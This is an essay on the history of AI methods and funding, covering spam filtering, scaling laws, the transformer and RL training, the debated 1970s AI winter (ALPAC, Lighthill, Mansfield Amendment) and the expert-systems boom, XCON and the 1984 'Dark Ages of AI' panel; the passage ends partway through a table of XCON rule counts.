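# Surprises and winters in the history of AI, and what they imply for predicting new architectures

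## The methods of AI and how they succeeded one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as using language, recognising objects or proving theorems. The name comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), written for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its list of topics included two very different approaches. One was to have the machine manipulate words according to rules of reasoning. The other was to arrange "neuron nets", networks of simulated nerve cells, so that they form concepts.

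Both ideas have been in and out of favour since. The dominant method of a period is the approach that most leading work uses at the time. AI has had about half a dozen dominant methods, with sharp falls in funding between some of them. Since 2017, leading work has come to use the transformer, a neural network design, and researchers disagree about what will replace it, or whether anything will soon.

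### One task, two approaches

Suppose a program has to sort incoming e-mail into spam and not spam.

Symbolic AI is built from explicit symbols and rules written by people. For example, a programmer might write a rule that marks a message as junk if the subject line contains "Free Money" and the sender is not in the address book. The program checks each message against its list of rules, and anyone can read them to see why it classified a message as it did. Commercial mail programs already worked this way in the 1990s, and Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described the problems in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). Users had to be skilled enough to write good rules, and they had to keep rewriting them as the spam changed. The rules also gave only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. This matters because losing a real letter is much worse than letting an advertisement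 through.

A neural network is a model of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from data. To filter mail with one, a programmer first turns each message into numbers, for instance a 1 for every word in a long vocabulary that occurs in the message and a 0 for every word that doesn't. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the connection strengths, and passes a result on to further units. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the message is junk. The strengths start out random, so the output is useless at first. The programmer then runs thousands of already sorted messages through the network, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusts every strength in the direction that would have reduced the error, so the programmer doesn't have to write rules about phrases like "free money". Google (2015)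 announced that Gmail's filter had begun to use such a network for the spam that most resembles wanted mail, and that users' clicks on "Report spam" train its filters. The company reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox, but it published no comparison with its earlier filter.

Between these two lies the filter that Sahami and colleagues built themselves. It has no layers of units, but it does learn. From a set of sorted messages it estimates how often each feature $x_i$ (a word, say) turns up in junk and how often in legitimate mail, and then it multiplies:

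$$P(\text{junk} \mid x) \propto P(\text{junk}) \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{junk})$$

The filter calculates the same product for legitimate mail, compares the two, and marks a message as junk only if the probability of junk exceeds 99.9%. The researchers trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it marked as junk was junk. They then added about 35 telltale phrases and 20 other clues that they had thought up by hand, such as the hour of arrival (most junk came at night) and the type of address the message came from. The figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. The test was small, but it shows that in this kind of statistical learning people still chose most of the clues that made the difference, while the program learned how much weight to give them. A deep network, which has many layers of units, learns the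 clues as well.

### The vocabulary of learned systems

Training sets a model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as connection strengths. A program runs the model on examples, measures the error (the "loss"), changes each parameter to reduce it, and repeats. Language models are usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, of which two produce the prediction and four work out the corrections. A model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens therefore needs $C \approx 6ND$ FLOP. The larger of the first transformers took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train in 2017, and Gopher,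 a 2021 language model, took $5.76 \times 10^{23}$, some 25,000 times as much. The Dartmouth proposers had thought the limits of their machines were a smaller obstacle than people's inability to write good programs for them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems that work in different ways. One widely used benchmark is the set of 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Every answer is a number, so a program can mark it. A score on this benchmark is evidence of a system's ability at contest mathematics, and weaker evidence of its ability at anything else.

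Architecture is the design of a model's parts and how information passes between them. In a recurrent network, the main design for text before 2017, the state at each word depends on the state at the word before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the computer therefore has to calculate the states one at a time, so training time grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available. The transformer avoids this by relating all positions in the text to one another directly through attention (a weighted average of information from other positions), but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

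The training recipe is everything besides the architecture that shapes a model: the data, the objective, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and how compute is divided between model size and data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the layers and their connections under "Model Architecture" and the 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, the eight processors and the optimiser under "Training". Someone could keep the architecture and replace everything in the training section.

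*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two transformers trained with the same amount of compute. The earlier one, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team trained the other, Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, by more than seven percentage points on one widely used benchmark of exam questions, and needed less compute to run. Almost all of the difference came from how the team had divided the compute between model size and training data.

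### Scaling laws

The split came from a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, where data was plentiful, the loss followed

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

with $N_c$ a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. That is a small gain but a very regular one. Taken at face value, the formula implies that halving the loss by size alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

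Such a formula can also guide how to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, and developers built very large models on that basis. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their own law to more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team having used the same training length, and the same schedule for shrinking the size of the adjustments, for every model. This made training on less text look less effective than it could be, which tilted the advice towards size. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

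The corrected rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives that figure, but notes that developers now often deliberately go far beyond it, since a small model trained for longer costs less to run. But the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays constant across compute budgets only because two separately fitted exponents, one for model size and one for data, happen to be nearly equal. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it also remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all. A scaling law summarizes experiments on a particular kind of model trained with a particular recipe. The 2020 law fitted its data over many orders of magnitude, yet a change of recipe overturned its advice two years later.

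### The order of events

The table lists the dominant methods in order. Its third column carries on with the spam example, purely as an illustration.

| Period | Dominant method | How it would sort the mail | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 on | Search and logic | Tries out chains of inference from general axioms until one reaches a verdict | Starting point |
| 1970s and 1980s | Knowledge and expert systems | Applies hundreds of specific rules from an experienced postmaster | Architecture, loosely speaking: a large store of rules beside a program that applies them |
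| 1990s and 2000s | Statistical learning | Weighs words and other clues by their frequency in sorted mail | Architecture, and training becomes central |
| From 2012 | Deep networks | Learns from sorted mail which clues matter, layer upon layer | Architecture and training recipe |
| From 2017 | Transformers | Relates every word of the message to every other word | Architecture |
| From 2024 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on top of transformers | Writes out its reasoning before the verdict, after training that rewarded correct verdicts | Training recipe only |

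Some of the marks in the last column are debatable. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, has no training recipe in the modern sense, so any change in the first two rows counts as architecture almost by default. The 2012 row is debatable because the field's dominant architecture changed, but to a design whose basic idea was decades old. Neural networks were already on the Dartmouth list, and Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto demonstrated their ability in 2012 by winning that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition by more than 10 percentage points.

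The novelty is easier to locate in the last two rows. In 2017 it was in the layers, while the data were standard translation sets. In 2024 the layers were standard and the novelty was in the training, which used reinforcement learning. In this method the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early case in detail. The team took a language model it had already trained and had it write 16 answers to each question. A program checked the final answers, and training then favoured those that scored above their group's average. At this stage nobody supplied worked solutions. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with no change to the architecture. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and part of the gain comes from the trained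 model writing much longer answers, which takes more compute every time it runs. Even so, a gain this large makes it hard to assume that the next row must be a new architecture.

The middle rows of the table rest on some evidence besides historians' judgement. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in the abstracts of the artificial-intelligence section of arXiv, a public archive of research papers. "Logic", "rule" and "constraint" became less common, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. The shift away from hand-written knowledge was complete by the early 2000s, which Hao explains by saying that useful systems needed too many rules for people to write. Neural networks pulled ahead of the other learning methods only after 2012. The archive's section holds only a fraction of each year's work, and it begins in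 1993, so the counts don't cover the first two rows.

Hao also gives a different chronology, with a new method in every decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, then Bayesian networks (probability models related to the spam filter above), then support vector machines (another statistical method), then neural networks again. It differs most from the table in the early decades, since symbolic work is usually thought to have led from the start. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington whom she interviewed, expected the pattern to continue, which would mean the era of deep learning might end in the 2020s.

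The deep learning period has not ended yet. In 2026 the editors of *MIT Technology Review*, which had published Hao's count, considered what comes after large language models, and TechTarget reports that they said it might be more large language models. By Domingos's way of counting, the method has not changed since 2012, with three years of the decade left. The table shows two changes in that time, both within deep learning and one of them since he spoke. The rate of change a forecaster infers from this history therefore depends on how finely the table divides methods, and that has to be settled before asking what the sequence implies about the next one.

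## What an AI winter is, and whether the 1970s were one

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply and stay low. Popular histories usually list two, the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second starting in the late 1980s. But winters are hard to count because the definition combines four quantities that can, at least in principle, be measured separately.

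Two of them concern funding. Government money is what public agencies spend on AI research, and private money is what companies and investors spend on it. The other two concern interest. The size of the research community is how many people work on AI, study it or go to its conferences, and public attention is how much people outside the field write and read about it.

These four can move in different directions. In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research funder inside the US Defense Department, paid generously for AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Yet the phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped becoming more common in print for a few years in the middle of that decade. A government can also cut off a laboratory while companies hire its staff. Attention is especially hard to interpret, because a book attacking AI adds to it as much as a book praising AI does.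 Anyone who claims a winter took place should therefore specify which of the four fell, in which country, and for how much of the field. The usual evidence for a first winter is mainly two reports and a law, all concerning government funding.

### Machine translation after 1966

The earlier of the two reports came out eight years before the winter is supposed to have started. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported research on machine translation for about a decade when they asked for outside advice. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee wrote that an agency could justify such work either as research on a hard intellectual problem or as development that promised early savings or better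 results. It judged that most of the support had been for the second reason, so it compared the machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

The committee defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text by algorithm, with no human editing. It concluded that nobody had done this for general scientific text and that no such system was "in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University tried to produce useful output but needed people to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

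The committee also cited a reading test on Russian documents. In physics, readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower with unedited machine translations than with human ones, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the comprehension gap to 13% in physics, but only to 23% in the earth sciences. One problem was that some programs printed several possible translations of a word, such as "safe/not dangerous/secure", and left the reader to choose.

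The economic argument would have been strong even if the programs had been much better. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and the whole country about $22 million. There were also more translators than work for them. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend substantial sums on mechanising a depressed industry with fewer than 5,000 workers.

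ALPAC wanted research on language to continue. Some at the Academy feared that the report, read in isolation, would end support for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as well. Pierce therefore added a recommendation to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on that field, spread over four or five centres.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". In *Machine Translation*, an overview of the same history, Hutchins puts the gap at about a decade, with a revival in the 1980s. Companies showed little interest in replacing the money, since experts from IBM and Bunker-Ramo had told the committee that they wouldn't advise their employers to set up a translation service. Machine translation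 after 1966 fits the definition of a winter better than anything else in this period, but it was only one branch of AI in one country.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the cut affected AI more generally. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outside view of the field, so in 1971 he approached Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. Lighthill (1972) describes his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the personal view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

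The independence of that view is doubtful. Drawing on Lighthill's papers, the historian Jon Agar argues in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council influenced the report's direction at the outset. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Council also seems to have worried about costs. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the report's whole purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. But Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, so he may well have reached the same conclusions without prompting.

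Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system, to help biologists and psychologists. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted of building robots and writing programs that imitate human abilities in small artificial settings, such as chess or a table of coloured blocks. Lighthill thought that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, but that each had more in common with its neighbouring field (control engineering for A, neurobiology for C) than with the other. The case for AI as a single field therefore depended on B, which he concluded was not succeeding.

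Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program looks for a plan by trying out sequences of actions, with ten options at each step. There are 100,000 plans of five steps and ten billion plans of ten steps, so a computer ten times as fast lets the program search only one step further. Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about the problem. His example of success was DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of a molecule from mass-spectrometer data. After some 25 years of work, chess programs played like good amateurs at an English county club, and he credited this mainly to the human-written formula for judging positions. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

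The field's leaders objected strongly. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the Dartmouth organisers, pointed out in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill listed many researchers he had consulted but referred to no specific papers. McCarthy also confirmed there that the Council wanted help in deciding on grant requests. He later added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But Lighthill's three categories were less foreign to the field than its defenders suggested. Agar notes that Michie had divided the field in almost the same way for the Council in the mid-1960s, drawing it as a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them.

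Lighthill's point about knowledge has held up best. During the 1970s, American researchers moved away from general problem solvers and towards programs that held a lot of specialist knowledge. This suggests that his evidence supported redirecting the funding as much as withdrawing it.

The Council published the survey in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report*, with comments by four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Accounts differ on how many universities kept their support afterwards. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes an account in which the government used the report as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. In other accounts, three kept it: Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

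Edinburgh, the supposed target, is on that list. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill was not a neutral witness. A month earlier, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Public money returned on a large scale only in the early 1980s, with the government's Alvey programme. Judged by government funding, Britain did have an AI winter, and it lasted most of a decade.

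### The law on military research

ARPA was central to the American part of the story. In the 1960s it supported AI without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. Congress then restricted military research to work with a military purpose, in a provision that most writers call the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. Some date it to 1969, while Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column gives 1973.

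The restriction on Defense Department research was law before the end of 1969, so it cannot date from 1973. In April 1970 Mansfield asked the GAO, the audit office of Congress, to check how the department was applying it. The GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* identifies the restriction as section 203 of Public Law 91-121. Congress numbers its laws in order of enactment, and the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-171* (1969), fifty laws later, is dated 29 December 1969. Section 203 limited the department's research funds for fiscal year 1970 to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function or operation. It covered the whole department, of which ARPA was one part.

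Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, too late to have inspired the law. Haigh traces the law to worries during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Those worries had nothing to do with whether AI worked. If the law alone had been enough to cause a winter, the winter should have begun in 1970, but the law's effect seems to have been more gradual. ARPA, the defense research agency later renamed DARPA, came to want a more direct military justification for research and attached more conditions to its money, while responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science Foundation.

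The robotics researcher Hans Moravec told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at the agency had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year, to almost nothing. Another common story is that the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University, worth $3 million a year, in 1974. That story is harder to assess, because the speech programme ran for its planned five years and Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when it ended in 1976. These anecdotes make it likely that particular laboratories lost money, but they don't show what happened to the national total.

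### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered, but claims that AI as a whole kept growing. He looked for numbers that might show otherwise.

The main measure is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading society of computer scientists. The group roughly doubled in size between 1969 and 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, when it had 1,241 members. By the middle of 1978, when the supposed winter was more than half over, it had 3,500. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so a general rise in the number of computer scientists doesn't fully explain SIGART's growth. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The early figures are also relevant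 to the Mansfield Amendment, because the doubling came in the four years after it became law.

Conferences also suggest that the field wasn't shrinking in the 1970s, though they are weaker evidence. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1977, which the historian Pamela McCorduck compared with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth in 1956. The field was clearly large by 1977, but without attendance figures for the years between, we can't tell whether numbers dipped in 1974 or 1975. In 1979 AI researchers also founded their own national association, which they would have been unlikely to do if the field were shrinking.

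To measure public attention, Haigh used Google's Ngram viewer, which charts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of printed English. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, while "cybernetics" and "automata", names for older and related lines of work, declined sharply. Some of the rise could therefore come from writers using "artificial intelligence" where they would once have used "cybernetics". The chart also can't separate praise from criticism, and there was plenty of criticism. Still, it shows no clear collapse of attention.

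But none of these figures measures funding, and people didn't need a grant to join the special interest group. The group's own bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Some of the 3,500 members presumably belonged to that last set. Membership could have tripled while the laboratories that did much of the leading work were losing contracts. That would have squeezed the elite of a growing field, which is close to what Haigh himself describes.

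### Whether the money fell

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates its "boomtimes" from about 1975 to 1985, starting in the second year of the supposed winter. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson grants that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report "caused difficulties for basic AI research during the 1970s", but says the promise of important applications kept up overall funding from government and industry.

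Nilsson's account is interesting because he worked at SRI, a California research institute that was one of the few dominating the field and would have been expected to suffer in a winter. In May 1973 he and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers about the Lighthill report. The laboratories' complaints could be true even if his account is right, since total funding can hold steady while money moves from open-ended research to applications. But his account is one participant's judgement, made decades later, and the passage contains no figures.

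Almost the only evidence on private money is that AI had produced very little of commercial value in its first decades, so there can't have been much to lose. That fits a field that depended on a few public sponsors, with elite laboratories that were vulnerable when one of those sponsors changed its rules.

The measures moved in different directions between 1974 and 1980. The research community grew quickly, and attention to AI rose, at least in print. Private funding probably held steady or grew from a low base, though the evidence is thin. Government funding fell sharply in Britain. In the United States, some prominent laboratories lost part of their government funding, but the total may have risen or fallen. Since a winter requires funding and interest to fall together and stay down, AI as a whole did not have one in these years. "The British funding cuts of the 1970s" would be a more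 accurate name for the best-supported part of the story. American research on neural networks also lost most of its funding around 1970, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, but neural networks, like machine translation, were one branch of the field.

Expectations did fall in the 1970s, though none of the four measures tracks them. The early researchers had expected machines with general intelligence within a few decades, but Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed this as a medium-term possibility. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 as in a state of "explosive growth". By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations failed on bigger tasks. People who had entered the field to build a thinking machine could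 easily remember those years as bleak, regardless of changes in funding or membership.

Such people also had an outsized part in telling the story. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. At least six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, and Simon's academic descendants. Haigh adds, in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on AI as a brand, that seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977 and that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The researchers who gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs came largely from these institutions, where any loss of ARPA money hurt most. Someone who started an AI group at a smaller university in 1975 had no big ARPA contract to lose and probably no reason to write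 a memoir about the experience.

Insiders later wrote histories organised around shifts in government funding, so a cut at a few laboratories can easily look like a turning point for the whole field. Haigh blames online summaries more than scholarly books for the fixed dates of 1974 and 1980. He accepts the idea of an AI winter, and in the same slides he calls the 1990s winter real.

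## The expert-systems boom and the collapse of the late 1980s

Haigh does accept that a winter began in the late 1980s. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump after a bubble in expert systems. Companies bought these programs to do the work of scarce specialists, and several governments promoted them for fear of falling behind. Much of what went wrong resulted from how the programs worked and how much labour it took to keep them correct.

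### Rules, engine and engineer

An expert system consists mainly of a set of rules and an inference engine. Each rule gives some conditions and the conclusion to draw, or the action to take, when they hold. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies a rule that fits, adds the result to the facts and starts again. The engine contains nothing about the subject, so it can be reused with other rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed the medical rules from MYCIN, its program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept the rest as EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that could hold rules about another subject.

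Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so MYCIN's rules came with certainties, numbers that expressed how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion in a doctor's judgement. Here are two simplified rules in the same manner. If the bacteria in a blood sample are rod-shaped and grow without oxygen, they are *Bacteroides*, a gut bacterium, with certainty 0.6. If the patient has recently had bowel surgery, they are *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.4. When a patient meets both sets of conditions, the engine combines the two numbers:

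$$0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.76$$

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between its conclusion and full certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order makes no difference (starting with the second rule gives $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6$, also 0.76), and the total never exceeds 1. But the formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so anyone who adds a rule has to know the existing ones. Suppose someone adds a third rule, also at 0.4, about patients with a recent abdominal incision. Bowel surgery normally leaves an incision, so the new rule raises the certainty to 0.856 without adding any information about the patient.

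A "knowledge engineer" wrote the rules. In Haigh's description, the engineer interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules would bring a program to the level of a skilled professional.

Ordinary software has expertise in it too. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program, which contains knowledge of accounting and tax. Its programmers have usually fixed in advance how the program will use that knowledge. With a knowledge-based version, employees could also ask hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change their tax bill.

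### XCON

The standard evidence that expert systems were profitable came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC let customers choose the parts of a VAX computer almost freely. A typical order contained about 90 components, chosen from some 420, and about a fifth of orders lacked something the machine needed. DEC's staff had to find the gaps and work out where every part and cable went. Several attempts to automate this task with conventional programs had failed.

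John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a program for it, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. His 1980 paper *R1* gives some of the rules in English. One is roughly that if the program is assigning devices, and there is an unassigned disk drive of a certain kind, and two suitable controllers are free, it should connect the drive to both. The 1980 version had 772 rules. Of these, 480 were about configuration (the number most accounts give), and the rest were general rules the program needed to use the configuration rules.

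On average, any of three rules could follow the one just applied, and an order took about 800 steps. A blind search could therefore have involved as many as $3^{800}$ sequences, a number with 382 digits. Lighthill had criticized AI for this kind of combinatorial explosion. XCON mostly avoided it because its rules were specific enough to identify an acceptable next step without trial and error. The only part of the task that sometimes required it to generate several options was ordering certain modules on a shared connection. Lighthill's remark that programs succeed when people supply a lot of knowledge fits XCON well.

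Collecting the program's knowledge was slow. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that a few days of tutoring and two manuals were enough for a prototype of about 250 rules, which could handle simple orders. DEC's experts then pointed out mistakes in its output, and within five months it had about 750 rules. The special cases had taken about twice as many rules as the basic task. In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, so DEC began using it in January 1980.

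DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, two of which (bad input and confusion by the person reporting) were not the program's fault. That leaves genuine faults in roughly a quarter of orders. McDermott's explanation is that the program had been tried on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its test.

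XCON did get better. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Its savings are less clear. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year, the Middlesex page gives $25 million a year, and another common figure is $40 million over six years. All of these are large sums for one program, but the highest annual figure is about six times the lowest, and the claims originated with DEC, which also sold computers to AI developers.

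McDermott thought luck had played a part. He and DEC almost began with the older PDP-11 range, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. The VAX task was "a perfect size", hard enough to be interesting and small enough to finish. A company that read about XCON and chose its own task could not be sure that the task would be as suitable.

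### The boom

Many companies looked into expert systems, and start-ups sold expert-system shells, consulting and versions of Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages that AI researchers favoured. Two companies from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp quickly. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. Peter Hart, who had built an expert system for geologists before starting his own company, recalled that a new company seemed to form every week. By 1985 corporations were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments.

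Governments joined in, mostly because of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States, presenting the project as an economic threat and calling for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain started the Alvey programme, the European Community started ESPRIT, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

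The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware, so the initiative funded chips and parallel computers as well as AI.

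Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started at MCC, was even more ambitious. Expert systems failed outside their narrow subjects, and Lenat thought the remedy was to write down everyday knowledge, about an encyclopedia's worth. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Haigh puts the resources at 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures look high for a single project, since 400 people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years in five years, and they may describe the whole MCC consortium.

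### The 1984 panel

In 1984, while money was still pouring in, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting in Austin on whether the funding would last. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a warning. Popular histories sometimes credit that warning to John McDermott, who built XCON, but he sat on the same panel and argued roughly the opposite.

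Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years on. Strategic Computing has collapsed because its vehicles don't work, the Fifth Generation has made no progress, every start-up has failed, and the large companies have lost interest. Nobody can get money for AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He didn't think this scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

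Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies such as Exxon and Hewlett-Packard were setting up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people to staff them, so some members had learned the subject from a book. He thought these groups would produce less than their employers expected. The heads of the companies would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the damage would spread from business to research funding.

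John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to lost funding. In his experience, customers were fairly cautious from the start. He thought someone who hoped for something extraordinary and got a helpful program would be better informed and carry on. He may have been generalising from DEC, which had put up with a year of faulty configurations. But when an audience member asked for examples of successful systems other than his own, he named several but couldn't say how much anyone used them or how much they saved.

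Ron Ohlander of DARPA also correctly predicted a shake-out among expert-system companies and the makers of AI computers. He thought government funding would hold up and probably grow. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had cut speech research sharply in the late 1970s, Ohlander replied that the chances of the same thing happening again were "nil".

Part of the scenario had already begun. A man from a large corporation told the panel that, to manage expectations, his group of four had replaced "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI".

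So insiders described the collapse in advance and in some detail. But most of the speakers, including the one whose description became famous, expected something milder.

### Rules that needed specialists

The first problem, maintenance, appeared at DEC itself. XCON's history supports the view of Stephen Polit, a DEC employee, who writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, since a program that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete.

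| Date | Rules in XCON | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | The prototype configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts have corrected its mistakes |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | Carnegie Mellon rewrites the program and removes redundant rules |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New functions and corrections add rules |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | XCON covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
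| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

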